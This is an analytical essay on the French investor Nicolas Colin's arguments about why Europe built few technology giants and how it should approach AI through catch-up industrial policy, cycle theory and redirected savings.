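# Nicolas Colin on industrial policy for European AI

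## Who is Nicolas Colin, and why does he think Europe built so few technology giants?

Nicolas Colin is a French essayist, investor and former civil servant who writes about technology and economic development. He argues that Europe should behave like a developing economy by mastering and improving existing technology, moving its savings into productive firms, and leaving the race for the next breakthrough to the United States. This is an argument about industrial policy, meaning state action to build up chosen industries through money, purchases, rules or infrastructure. It matters for artificial intelligence because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, and European governments have to decide whether and how to respond.

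Venture capital is money that specialised funds put into young, risky companies in exchange for shares, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Growth capital is the larger investment that comes later, when a young company already sells a product and needs to expand. A national champion is a company that a government favours so that it can compete abroad or secure supply at home. Colin also uses that phrase, in quotation marks, for companies that do well in one country and remain obscure everywhere else.

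### From the finance ministry to The Family

Colin studied computer science at Telecom Bretagne, an engineering school, according to platform.coop's *Nicolas Colin*. He graduated just after the dotcom crash, when engineering had suddenly lost its appeal, as he told Demetri Kofinas on the podcast Hidden Forces in December 2025. He turned to public administration, studied at Sciences Po and the École nationale d'administration, which trained France's senior officials, and joined the finance ministry's inspectorate. With Pierre Collin, a member of the Conseil d'État, he led a government report on how to tax the digital economy. Colin plays down regulation as a cause of Europe's trouble, and he has experience as a regulator. He sat on the board of the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, after the Speaker of the National Assembly nominated him, according to OuiShare Fest's *Nicolas Colin*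 (2015).

He then tried to found a startup and, in his words, "failed miserably". In January 2013 he launched The Family in Paris with Alice Zagury, who had worked at France's first startup accelerator, and Oussama Ammar, a serial entrepreneur. An accelerator gives new companies training and contacts in their early months, usually for a small share of the business. O'Brien (2022) reports in *The Family feud* that The Family took 3% of some of the startups that passed through. It grew to have offices in London, Paris and Berlin, and stopped investing in 2021. Colin now puts the portfolio at about a hundred companies. He told investors in 2022 that it had more than 120, and in 2015 he claimed 350, presumably on a looser count.

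In the firm's last years, some of its investors complained publicly that the founders had stopped telling them how their investments were performing, and in 2022 Colin and Zagury accused Ammar of embezzling €3m. A UK court found Ammar liable for fraud in 2025 and ordered him to pay £6.48m in damages, as Leprince-Ringuet (2026) reports in *The Family cofounder Oussama Ammar faces tax fraud probe, reports say*. Ammar denies the accusations. Colin stopped publishing his newsletter while he restructured the firm, and resumed it in 2025. The newsletter, now called Drift Signal, contains most of the ideas discussed here. He is also head of research at Vsquared Ventures, which invests in deep tech (companies whose products depend on hard science or engineering), according to Vsquared's *Nicolas Colin*.

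These posts give him a financial interest in the policies he discusses. He still manages The Family's portfolio, which he valued in 2022 at about €70m on €23m invested, and he advises investment firms. If European governments steered savings towards European companies, the shares he manages would probably gain value, and a fund like Vsquared would find it easier to raise money and to sell its holdings. He is open about part of this, and told Kofinas that he has "vested interests in Europe catching up". But he also announced in 2023 that "the door is closing on startups", according to Hidden Forces' *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, even though he holds a hundred of them. His calls for more capital deserve more scrutiny than his pessimism about startups, which runs against his financial interest.

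### Capital, know-how and rebellion

At The Family, Colin dealt with everyone who was neither a founder nor an investor, including officials, corporate managers, journalists and think tanks. He says he was "kind of like the foreign minister for the startup world". He told governments that the car and mass production first brought inequality and bitter conflict between workers and employers, and that Western states built the social insurance that spread the gains only after the Second World War. He therefore urged Europe to welcome digital companies and design new institutions to share what they earn, whereas lobbyists usually ask for lower taxes and fewer rules.

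In his October 2015 essay *What Makes an Entrepreneurial Ecosystem?*, which the blog Green Changemakers (2015) reposted, Colin wrote that startups need capital, know-how and rebellion. Capital covers money and infrastructure, and know-how means engineers, designers and salespeople. Rebellion is the urge to challenge the status quo. Without it, a talented person would take a better-paid job at an established firm. Countries differ in which of the three they combine.

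| What comes together | Colin's name for the economy | His example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | Rent-seeking | Gulf oil states |
| Know-how | Contractor | India's IT services |
| Rebellion | Subsistence | Berlin's marginal artists |
| Capital and know-how | Efficiency | Germany |
| Know-how and rebellion | Playground | Israel in the 1980s |
| Capital and rebellion | Financial | London before its fintech boom |
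| All three | Entrepreneurial | Silicon Valley |

Colin was puzzled that France had plenty of capital, engineers and founders willing to challenge protected trades, yet produced no dominant technology company. He argued that these never came together. Owners of capital could live off property and protected trades such as taxis and pharmacies, so they had no reason to risk money on startups. The research tax credit subsidised engineers' salaries at every sort of company, so a promising startup could not outbid a dull IT contractor for them. Founders who challenged a protected trade faced lawsuits, and some spent nights in prison.

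Colin doubted that governments could plan an entrepreneurial economy. Citing the economist Josh Lerner, he wrote that every methodical attempt by a state or a big corporation to create one had failed, "at a 100% rate", and he named the technology park of Sophia-Antipolis as the French example. His own examples don't support so broad a claim. In the same essay, he credits Yozma, an Israeli government programme that attracted American venture capital, with changing everything in Israel, and he praises British ministers and regulators for their part in London's fintech sector. These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that a state cannot produce founders but can supply something that is missing where they are already at work.

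### What he took from Janeway, and where he stands near Mazzucato

The larger role Colin now gives the state owes much to Bill Janeway, a venture capitalist at Warburg Pincus from 1988 to 2006 and the author of *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*. Colin read the book, wrote to him, had lunch with him in Paris and came to treat him as a mentor. His review for Le Monde in May 2018, *The Pas de Deux of the State and Venture Capital*, sets out Janeway's theory. Most innovation fails, so nobody who wants a return on each project will pay for it. The money comes from states that pursue a mission without seeking profit, or from investors in a speculative bubble who have stopped asking for profit. Between them they pay for what Janeway calls a platform, such as the railways or the internet. Venture capitalists then back companies that use the platform. They do need profits, which they make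 by selling their shares on a stock exchange or to a larger company.

From this Colin drew two reasons for Europe's lag. European venture funds had trouble selling their stakes, since New York's exchanges were far away and Europe had no Google or Tencent to buy startups in large numbers. And after 2008, European governments chose austerity when they might have paid for the next platform. Janeway, his teacher, was among those who objected when Colin predicted in November 2020 that America would become a technological laggard. Colin reported the objection in a newsletter listed in *Explorez tous les épisodes de Drift Signal*.

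Mariana Mazzucato, the economist who made the phrase "entrepreneurial state" famous, goes further than Janeway on what governments should choose. *Building the Entrepreneurial State* argues that governments should set the direction of innovation as well as pay to speed it up, and create markets as well as repair them. Since the public carries early risks, she also asks how it can share in the rewards, as *Innovation and Industrial strategy* explains.

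Colin took a similar view to hers on the state's role in setting direction, without naming her, in a newsletter from his years at The Family that the site Iris reposted. He discussed a working paper by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, which found that public research money attracts private money rather than driving it away. Colin accepted the finding but disagreed with people who concluded that a state need only put in money at the top. He wrote that public research, tax breaks for investors and easy ways to sell a company are mere enablers, and that a state must also name a goal as compelling as a war. His example is Frederick Terman, the Stanford provost, who cared little about the Cold War but a great deal about his university. Terman used defence money to build up Stanford, and the government got the research it was paying for.

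The two differ on how to share the profits. Colin says nothing in that newsletter about the state taking a share, and he expects redistribution to come from welfare institutions. He doesn't mind entrepreneurs exploiting public schemes, as long as the goal steers them in the right direction. But he wrote that support for a research field such as artificial intelligence "is not a direction". A government that announces billions for AI without saying which problem the AI should solve would therefore not meet his standard.

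### Fragmentation first

By February 2025, when politicians and AI companies gathered in Paris for a summit, Colin had a simpler explanation for Europe's record. *Le décrochage technologique européen, fatalité ou sursaut ?* (2025) begins by reviewing that record. He argues that Europe tried seriously to compete in the digital economy during the 2010s but produced little besides Spotify. Some companies withdrew to their home market. Others collapsed, including the payments firm Wirecard, the indoor-farming company Infarm and the battery maker Northvolt. Many became national champions, in his ironic sense of the term. He grants that plenty of these firms made money for their investors, but they never grew to the next size.

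He then considers the common explanations: too much regulation, too few persistent founders (as the investor Ian Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times), poor transfer of research from universities to companies, and too little capital. He rejects regulation as the diagnosis and sees fragmentation as the central problem. American companies cope easily with rules that differ from state to state, he argues, but a European company that expands abroad faces another culture and another language, which are harder to deal with. He thinks the lack of capital works together with fragmentation. Because markets are small and a few wealthy families control much of the investment, European companies rarely reach the scale that would attract venture capital.

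The mechanism is plausible, and it helps explain a puzzle for many Europeans, which is how American firms came to dominate the same divided continent. They arrived already large, having grown up in a single market of several hundred million people. But Colin offers little evidence that language and culture matter more than law. He observes that even Sifted, which covers startups across Europe, still writes its reports country by country. He also says that Brexit dealt the final blow to hopes of a unified European startup scene, but this example weakens his argument, because Brexit changed the law while leaving languages the same and hardly affecting culture. His list of failed companies adds little support, since Wirecard fell to accounting fraud and Northvolt could not make enough batteries, problems that have little to do with language.

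In the December 2025 interview his position is softer, and he lists regulations alongside language and culture as things that fragment Europe. The two positions are consistent if he means that the strictness of European rules does little harm while the differences between national rules do some. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, ranks differences in business regulation and taxation among the main barriers to growth, along with risk capital and the recruitment of talent, and proposes a single EU-wide form of incorporation. The order of causes matters because a parliament can create a common company form but not a common language.

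### The AI Act and the GDPR

Colin's 2025 essay does not mention the AI Act, the EU law that sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavy duties on the riskier ones. But if he is right that it is a mistake to blame strict rules for Europe's shortage of technology giants, weakening the Act would not produce many more. A single rulebook for the whole Union might even help a little, since companies would not have to learn 27. He made a related point about America in October 2020, when he called it a misconception that the United States has fewer regulations than Europe. His evidence was that the number of American lawyers rose from roughly 300,000 in 1970 to more than 1.2 million by 2010. This is weak evidence because lawyers also handle divorces, mergers and lawsuits, so their number is a poor measure of what a startup must do before it can sell its product.

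Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, from autumn 2025, makes the opposing case. Its author met an American entrepreneur in Palo Alto who was building software that adapts lessons to each child, and who said he would stay out of Europe. The Act classes his product as high-risk because it evaluates and directs learning. He would have to pass a conformity assessment, manage risks, govern and log data, inform users and arrange human oversight. The Act bans one feature outright, the reading of pupils' emotions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also limits data collection and fully automated decisions. The article cites Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, who said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by 20% relative to American ones. EPICENTER's *Europe’s TechReg Paradox* adds that such costs burden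 startups most, because large firms absorb them more easily.

The entrepreneur's story shows that the rules can keep a product out, but it shows less about why Europe lacks giants. An American product that stays away leaves room for a European rival, unless the same duties stop the rival too, and the story doesn't show that they do. A bigger problem is that the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and the AI Act became law in 2024, so neither can explain why the 2010s went badly from the start. Silicon Continent also points to the foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) of 2024, when American companies made 40, Chinese companies 15 and European ones three, but the Act's main duties did not yet apply. Fear of the coming rules may have put some people off. Still, Colin has the stronger argument about the decade he describes, at least where these two laws are concerned. Older national rules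 on tax, employment and company law could still be part of the explanation.

Better evidence would come from cases that separate the two causes. Germany and Austria share a language and the same EU law, while Germany and the Netherlands share only the law. If Colin is right, German startups should expand into Austria much more readily than into the Netherlands, even after allowing for market size. Products that barely depend on language offer another comparison. Algolia, from The Family's portfolio, sells a search tool to software developers worldwide. If European companies of that kind grow large more often than those selling to households, language and culture are a serious obstacle, but if they stall just as often, something else is holding them back.

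In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's heavy obligations by sixteen months, to December 2027, and little more took effect that August than a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, according to *Europe regulates the AI it doesn't build* (2026). The delay offers an imperfect test of Colin's view. If the Act was the obstacle, companies in fields it classes as high-risk, such as education, should now launch more products in Europe and raise more money than companies in fields it leaves alone. A clear jump would count against Colin. If there is none, his critics can still argue that founders stayed away because they expected the duties to return in 2027.

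## Why does he see AI as a late stage of the computing age?

Colin attributes Europe's poor record in the 2010s to fragmentation. His advice to leave the AI race to others depends on a second idea, that AI belongs to the end of the age of computing and networks. In a summer 2025 essay on what he calls late-cycle investment theory, he claims that this age has matured, so strategy, integration and finance now matter more than invention. If he is right, a European government that spends heavily to create an AI giant is joining a race that others have already won.

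### Perez's five revolutions

Colin took his framework from Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technology and finance whose work he found through Janeway's book. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected technologies, usually with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure, that lifts the whole economy for decades. By this definition, a single invention does not qualify, however powerful it is. She counts five revolutions, and Colin adds which countries led them.

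| Revolution | Began in the | In the lead, according to Colin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Industrial Revolution | 1770s | Britain |
| Steam and railways | 1830s | Britain |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | Germany and the United States |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1910s | United States |
| Computing and networks | 1970s | United States |

The lead can change hands when a new revolution starts, and Colin guesses that the next one will be electrification, with China in front.

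Each revolution has four phases. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor whose ideas Colin also uses, describes them in a 2025 article for Colossus. During irruption, a few enthusiasts experiment and almost everybody else ignores them. This phase began for computing in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor. A few years later a rival chip cost only $25, which allowed Steve Wozniak to build the prototype of the first Apple. The New York Times mentioned personal computers only four times in all of 1976. During frenzy, investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure until the bubble bursts, as the dotcom bubble did in 2000. During synergy, companies put the technology to profitable use across the economy, helped by the cheap capacity that speculators overbuilt. By maturity, most of the uncertainty has gone, the winners are hard to dislodge and growth slows. A full cycle lasts 50 to 60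 years, according to *10 July 2025. AI* (2025) in the newsletter Just Two Things, so the computing cycle should end between 2021 and 2031.

### Is the computing age old or middle-aged?

For Colin, the most important sign of maturity is that everyone knows which companies won. The big American technology companies secured their positions in the 2010s, which he counts as the synergy phase, and now they collect the profits. Investors have crowded into their shares. When he wrote in February 2025, the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and four others) made up nearly 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He compares them with the Nifty Fifty, the shares in companies such as General Electric and IBM that investors around 1970 considered safe. He also blames inflation on the technology's age, arguing that once computing stops raising productivity, new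 money pushes up prices instead of output. This argument doesn't easily explain why inflation fell after 2022 without a new technological revolution.

Colin also thinks the financial system is due for rebuilding, because finance is the last part of an economy to adapt to a new technology. The Bretton Woods system of 1944 tied the dollar to gold, and he argues that the supply of gold could not keep up with the growth that mass production made possible. President Nixon ended that link in 1971, the New York Stock Exchange ended fixed brokers' commissions in 1975, and London deregulated its markets in 1986. Colin sees a new Nixon shock in 2025, when Donald Trump raised tariffs, put pressure on the Federal Reserve and promoted stablecoins, which are digital tokens exchangeable for dollars.

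Perez agrees that AI belongs to the computing revolution, but she places that revolution near its middle. She regards giant new monopolies and rising populism as typical of the turning point, the break between the speculative first half of a revolution and the broad prosperity that can follow. She compares AI to plastics, which spread through every industry midway through the age of mass production without starting a revolution of their own. She also lists Bretton Woods among the arrangements that prepared the post-war boom, so a financial overhaul can also come mid-revolution. Colin's dominant companies and his financial reset therefore fit her dating as well as his. The concentrated stock market adds little evidence, since it follows from the dominance of a few companies. Kofinas raised a version of this objection, asking Colin why political unrest did not suggest an earlier phase, and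 Colin again pointed to the known winners.

The spending on AI is just as ambiguous. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to put $750bn into data centres in 2025 and 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). Colin sees established companies spending heavily on a problem they already understand, while a follower of Perez can see this as the overbuilding that precedes a crash and then a golden age.

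His better evidence is how far computing has already spread. In a passage quoted by Just Two Things, he writes that it has reached most of the sectors where it can plausibly work, and that healthcare delivery, education, construction and government services may mark its natural limits. But Neumann estimates that professional services, healthcare, education, finance and creative work make up between a third and a half of the world economy, and that automation has so far done little for their productivity. If AI changes that, a large part of the computing age's growth is still to come. Perez and Colin would both tell a government to put the technology to wide use, but they would disagree about the prospects of new companies. Colin's dating implies that these companies have mostly missed their chance, while Perez's leaves them decades of expansion.

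### Two arguments from ChatGPT

Colin's case about AI in particular rests on what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One of his arguments is about the invention itself:

1. People are slow to understand a radical innovation, so rivals are slow to copy it.
2. Everybody understood ChatGPT at once, and within months the big technology companies had similar models.
3. Therefore ChatGPT was not a radical innovation, and AI continues what computing had been doing for decades.

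His other argument is about who can profit, and it begins with a premise from Neumann:

1. A startup can win a dominant position only while uncertainty keeps established companies away.
2. AI showed surprisingly little uncertainty once ChatGPT had succeeded.
3. Without uncertainty, success depends on money and chips, and established companies have more of both.
4. Therefore AI gives startups few chances to become giants.

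In Reaction Wheel's *Productive Uncertainty* (2020), Neumann uses "uncertainty" to mean a situation in which nobody can put even a probability on the outcome. With a new technology, the uncertainty is about whether it will work, and a working product settles that for everyone, including rivals. With a new market, the uncertainty is about who will want the product and for what, and it can last for years after the launch. Amazon used those years to build its brand while Barnes & Noble hesitated. Startups therefore do better in new markets than with new technologies, which established companies copy as soon as their own customers want them.

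This observation weakens Colin's first argument. If established companies copy working technology quickly at any point in the cycle, their speed after ChatGPT shows how much they already had, not that computing is old. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based, in 2017, and the big companies had the data centres and engineers to use it. X-rays were a major discovery, yet they also spread quickly. Doctors in several countries were using them within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement at the end of 1895, because many laboratories already owned the necessary equipment.

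The instant recognition of AI's importance doesn't settle whether it is a late stage of the computing age either. The asset manager GMO (2026) argues that stock-market bubbles tend to form around innovations whose importance is obvious to everybody. Colin could answer that such bubbles come in the frenzy phase, years after the original invention, and Neumann's count of newspaper articles from 1976 supports him. But one overlooked invention in the 1970s doesn't prove that every revolution begins in obscurity.

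The argument about startups is stronger, but Colin starts from too late a date. OpenAI began work in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It was then far from clear that a chatbot would attract a mass public, or what people would use it for. By Neumann's own theory, this doubt gave both companies time to learn. Neumann describes how Genentech benefited from similar doubt when it entered an existing market, human insulin, with a new technology, genetic engineering. Large drug companies held back because they doubted that the process would work on a commercial scale, and meanwhile Genentech acquired practical know-how that protected it better than its patents did. An AI company that sells a model's answers but keeps the model to itself can protect its know-how in much the same way.

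In the February 2025 essay, Colin wrote that AI had seemed to depend on financial power and access to chips, at least until the recent breakthrough by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the best American models with much less computing power. He did not take the point further. DeepSeek is more evidence for his argument that rivals catch up fast, but it weakens his claim that AI depends on money and chips, because it shows that a newcomer can catch up without the budget of Google or Microsoft.

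### Toyota's suppliers

Colin compares AI to lean production, the method Toyota and other Japanese carmakers used to cut waste from mass production, which Western manufacturers later copied. Lean production made an old system more efficient and prolonged its life, and he expects AI to do the same for computing. If he is right, governments should expect new AI companies to resemble the Japanese makers of car parts, specialised suppliers that each provide one hard-to-make component in a larger industrial chain. These companies could be excellent and profitable, but Colin writes that they will not become technology giants.

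Colin's argument has some fairly clear consequences for startups, though he does not turn it into a programme for them. A ministry would do better to measure how many factories and hospitals use a European supplier's AI, and whether it has made them more productive, than to count "unicorns", startups worth more than a billion dollars. Public support would go to companies with industrial customers and deep technical skill, and officials would not treat the sale of a startup to a larger European manufacturer as a failure. This approach resembles China's AI policy, which concentrates on industrial uses, according to research by the think tank RAND that Just Two Things cites.

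The comparison also offers Europe a more hopeful lesson than the one Colin draws. Toyota's suppliers stayed in the background, but Toyota became one of the world's largest companies by using the new method better than anyone else. Neumann gives a European example, IKEA, in his own comparison of AI with container shipping. The American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean launched the first container ship in 1956. By the mid-1960s the idea had clearly worked, so every large shipping line copied it, and a price war destroyed most of the profits. McLean sold out in 1969, and Neumann can find only one other person who grew rich from the shipping itself. The big winners were companies that shipped goods cheaply, such as IKEA. It was a provincial Scandinavian retailer in 1972 and had become the world's largest furniture seller by 2008. If AI follows the same course, Europe's best hope for a giant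 may be a manufacturer or service company that few people associate with AI.

### Anthropic and the pace of progress

Neumann also advised investors to avoid companies that build AI models, because competition and high costs would leave only a few, each funded and owned by a large technology company. Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its shares closed 17% higher. That made the five-year-old startup worth about $1.75 trillion. Amazon and Google had invested billions in it, so Neumann was right about the funding, but neither company owns it.

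This company is a very clear exception to Colin's forecast that AI companies will be specialised suppliers. Its share price is a bet on future profits and could collapse. SpaceX, which went public in June at an even higher value, has since lost some of it. Most other AI startups, including France's Mistral, are far smaller and could still become specialised suppliers. But Colin argued that the conditions for new giants had gone, and even one new giant shows that they still existed somewhere.

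AI progress has also sped up, which is odd for a mature technology. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to around when models began to reason step by step before answering, although one of its four measures showed no change. Colin can reply that lean production also improved quickly late in the age of mass production. Still, the acceleration better fits Burnett's view in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*. He accepts Perez's model but thinks AI is the core of a new revolution.

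The speed at which followers have kept up, from the big technology companies after ChatGPT to DeepSeek two years later, supports Colin's view. If AI were mature, though, followers would catch up because the leaders had slowed down. Most of Epoch AI's measures suggest the opposite, so fast imitation is better evidence that knowledge spreads quickly. It may even count against his view that AI is a late stage of the computing age. Neumann wrote that AI could start a new revolution if experiments became cheap and nobody needed permission to try them, as with the $25 chip. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, partly meet those conditions, although training one from scratch is still very expensive.

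Small economic gains from AI would do little to show whether Colin's dating or one of the alternatives is right. Neumann cites forecasts that AI will add from about 1% to more than 7% to the world economy over ten years. A gain at the low end would be disappointing for a revolution, but revolutions also start slowly, and both electricity and the personal computer took about thirty years to reach half of American homes. A small gain would also fit poorly with the Toyota comparison, since a technology whose main purpose is efficiency should make companies noticeably more efficient.

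Colin's practical advice holds up better than his dating of the cycle. Wherever AI is in that cycle, Europe can follow at a short distance and at low cost, as long as knowledge keeps spreading and Chinese companies keep publishing their models. Followers can use the technology, but much of the profit may go to the leaders, and investors evidently think even a short lead is worth a great deal. Money did matter, as Colin said it would, but newer companies could raise it too. Anthropic raised about $81bn in a single share sale. The next three largest stock-market debuts on record are SpaceX, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix and the oil company Saudi Aramco. None of the four companies is European.

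## How would he raise and direct capital for a Europe that is catching up?

Even a follower in AI needs money for factories, power and growing companies. Colin's plan for raising it treats Europe as a developing economy, a comparison he knows will hurt European pride. In a 2019 newsletter, reproduced by Advisorpedia as *Europe Is a Developing Economy*, he argued that Europe is rich because it did well in the age of mass production, but that the shift to computing "reset all the clocks". The companies that shape the newer economy are American or Chinese, so in this field France and Germany have to catch up. In February 2025 Colin named the South Korea of the 1970s as the model. Korea learned to make cars well using technology from abroad. Hyundai's first model of its own, the Pony of 1975, had a Mitsubishi engine and a body designed in Italy. Economists call this catch-up development, growth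 by mastering and improving technology that others invented. Colin would apply it to renewable energy, infrastructure, digital services and semiconductors. He wants governments to back companies that export and to stop protecting inefficient ones.

His aim had become more modest by then. In 2019 he still wanted Europe to become a technology power with large companies of its own, as China had done by a different route from Silicon Valley's. By 2025 he had mostly given up on creating such companies, but he still favoured China's method.

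Others also apply the economics of latecomers to Europe. *Revisiting Friedrich List in a Time of Crisis* (Csontos and Drdlová, 2026) returns to the 19th-century German economist who wanted such countries to protect young industries from British competition. The American economist Paul Krugman thinks Europe's economy is in better shape than many people imagine, but this does little to weaken Colin's claim, which is about computing rather than the whole economy. A more serious objection is that Europe differs from Korea in the 1970s, which had low wages and too little capital. Europe has high wages and saves more than it invests at home, so its problem is where the money goes.

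### The Korean method

In *How Asia Works*, the journalist Joe Studwell examines why Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China pulled ahead while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines got stuck at middle incomes. Colin takes three policies from the book and adapts each to Europe.

| Policy | In East Asia, as Colin summarises Studwell | Colin's version for Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land reform | Farmers got their own land, so landlords could no longer take what they produced | Affordable city housing for service workers (2019); support for self-employment (2025) |
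| Export discipline | The state supported manufacturers only if they could compete abroad | Support for software and green-industry companies that win foreign customers |
| Repressed finance | Owners of capital had to invest mostly at home | Savings move from property into productive companies |

Export discipline makes directed credit workable. Park Chung-hee's government in Korea controlled the banks and could offer manufacturers very cheap loans. Officials are poor judges of which companies deserve such loans, but export sales gave them a test that was hard to fake, because foreign buyers had no reason to do the Korean government a favour. Companies that failed to sell abroad risked losing their next loan. The test also offers some protection against the usual danger of directed credit, that the money goes to the well connected. But a company can still cheat by selling abroad at a loss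 and living on the subsidy.

Park was a dictator, and companies had to please only his government. The EU has 27 governments, each with companies it would hate to see fail. In 2019, Colin himself asked whether European leaders could carry out his programme. He answered "Honestly, I don't think so", and added that he might not like to see the undemocratic alternative. The leaders' record supports his doubts. *Trump is right about Europe's weakness — and wrong about the cure*, from the Centre for European Reform, criticises them for failing to act on the fragmentation of markets and capital. It cites a European Central Bank finding that lowering trade barriers inside the EU to the Dutch level would add four times as much growth as analysts expect American tariffs to take away. If governments cannot agree to lower these barriers, they are unlikely to agree on whose company should lose its loan.

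They would also have to decide what counts as an export. A French company's sale in Germany is an export for France but a domestic sale for the EU. Counting such sales would fit Colin's diagnosis, since a company that sells across Europe's languages has overcome the fragmentation he complains about. It would also make the scheme less dependent on the United States. Korea could sell to a fairly open American market, whereas Colin expects Donald Trump's tariffs to leave direct investment as the main way for European companies to enter it.

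### Why American investors can afford long shots

Colin thinks American venture capital thrives on money left over from conventional investments. American financial markets are so deep and liquid (investors can trade large sums quickly without moving prices much) that almost any reasonable project can find money, and the capital that remains goes into long shots. In most other countries, he argues, a few rich families with a closed network of contacts dominate business, so there is less competition over what to fund. He bases this on another of Studwell's books, *Asian Godfathers*, and on his own experience in France and Germany. Europe's small national markets make the problem worse.

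This account is weakest on families. Wealth is more concentrated in the United States than in most of Europe, so the harm would have to come from the closed networks, which are difficult to measure. Sweden also fits poorly, because the Wallenberg family has had great influence over its industry for more than a century, yet the country produced Spotify, the one clear European success that Colin names.

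Banque de France (2026) explains the shortage without mentioning families. European savers prefer safe investments they can sell quickly. Institutions that invest on their behalf look for venture funds with a good record, a wide spread of companies and enough size to absorb large sums, but fragmented financial markets keep many European funds too small. Pension funds, the clearest example, put less than 0.1% of their capital into venture capital, against 3–5% in the United States, according to Kühn, King, Autret and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 European Deep Tech Report*.

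Philippe and Marques (2025), in *Europe's 19,3 Trillion Capital Shortfall*, add that people often underestimate Europe's shortage of long-term savings. Somebody who pays into a pension for forty years can wait for a startup to mature, while a bank depositor may want the money back tomorrow. If this is the main problem, Europe needs bigger pension funds more than it needs to end the dominance of a few families.

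### Who pays when a European company grows

Kühn and colleagues also show how the investors change as deep-tech companies grow. The table gives the share of money each group supplied in 2024 and 2025. Asia and the rest of the world supplied the remainder.

| Size of funding round | Company's own country | Elsewhere in Europe | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1m–4m | 66% | 20% | 9% |
| $15m–40m | 49% | 24% | 19% |
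| $100m–250m | 29% | 26% | 36% |
| Over $250m | 10% | 20% | 61% |

In funding rounds of $15m or more, European companies get 54% of the money from European investors, while American companies get 80% from American ones. European investors would need to supply another $4.0bn a year to match that share. Kühn and colleagues add $20.3bn a year because European startups reach such rounds only half as often as American ones. This larger figure holds only if Europe has enough good companies to invest in, and they say that a lack of capital is only part of the reason fewer startups get that far. They also have an interest in the answer, since two of the three firms behind the report are venture investors and its contributors include somebody from Vsquared, where Colin is head of research. But the gap extends beyond deep tech. *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026), a flyer from the EU's European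 Investment Fund, puts all late-stage venture investment at €15bn a year in Europe and €85bn in the United States.

Much of the American lead comes from AI. In deep tech that involves AI, American companies raised $122.6bn and European ones $10.2bn. In the rest of deep tech, the ratio was only about two to one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised $81bn. Simon King of the investment firm Lakestar, who co-wrote the report, concludes that others cannot compete with such sums on large language models. This resembles Colin's view, although DeepSeek came close with far less money. But King wants Europe to find growth capital for companies with wholly new AI designs, which would mean joining the next race for a breakthrough. Colin would rather leave that race to others.

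American investment can pay for engineers as well as European investment can, but the worry is that American buyers will later acquire the companies. They accounted for 73% of the value of European deep-tech acquisitions between 2019 and 2025, though only 40% of the deals. In 2019 Colin went further and argued, following Studwell, that development requires less dependence on foreign capital. His example was Malaysia, where foreign corporations came for cheap labour and contributed little else. He has since become more open to foreign capital, at least from China. On Hidden Forces in December 2025, he considered letting Chinese companies invest in Europe through joint ventures, so that Europeans could learn from them as China once learned from Western companies. This contradicts his earlier rule but still fits a strategy of catching up, in which what a country learns can matter more than who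 owns the factory.

### Companies that would leave anyway

Colin's interview with Martin Mignot shows that a shortage of money at home is only one reason to go to America. Mignot is a partner at Index Ventures, a venture capital firm founded in Geneva. Colin and Mignot were already connected through Index's 2013 investment in The Family, which Colin recalls in Drift Signal's *It's Easier to Be Born Global than to Become Global* (2025). For a book called *Winning in the US*, Index studied the expansion plans of hundreds of European companies and interviewed more than forty founders.

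Mignot told Colin in *Drift Signal* that the right way to expand depends mostly on how important the American market is and how the company sells. A mobile game maker such as Supercell can reach Americans from Helsinki because app stores and online advertising are global. In Colin's summary, a company that sells software to large organisations has to move its founders to San Francisco. Other European founders, such as those of Stripe and Datadog, start their companies in America, and Index counts those companies as American.

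More European capital would therefore be most useful to companies that can sell from Europe. A business-software company's customers would still be in America, so the capital might delay its move there or simply pay for it. Export discipline could even speed up the move by rewarding companies for winning American customers.

Index's recent successes also show what savers could lose if they had to invest at home. It was the largest shareholder in two non-European companies, Figma (design software) and Wiz (cybersecurity), and the second largest in a third, Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI.

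### What happens to €100

Colin's remedy is financial repression, meaning rules that steer savings into domestic or state-favoured assets, often at returns below inflation. In the February 2025 essay, he wants to use it to move money from speculative investments such as property into productive companies. He also wants financial measures to prevent excessive capital flight to American markets. He does not say which rules he would choose. Governments using financial repression have capped interest on deposits, made insurers and pension funds buy domestic assets, and restricted transfers abroad. Restricting transfers would conflict with the EU treaties, which protect the free movement of capital even to countries outside the Union.

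Suppose a saver puts €100 into an account that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 4%. After ten years the account holds about €122, but goods that cost €100 at the start cost €148. The savings buy only what €82 would have bought ten years earlier. Whoever borrowed the money gains the missing €18, because they repay it in euros that are worth less.

Whether Europe as a whole gains depends on what the borrower does with the money. If a company borrows the €100 at 2% and earns 3% a year on it, the company makes a profit even though the investment shrinks to €91 in real terms. Cheap credit can keep a wasteful business alive in this way, so Colin needs to combine it with export discipline or some other test. If the company earns 7% a year, the investment grows to €133 in real terms. The saver still gets €82, and the company's owners keep the rest.

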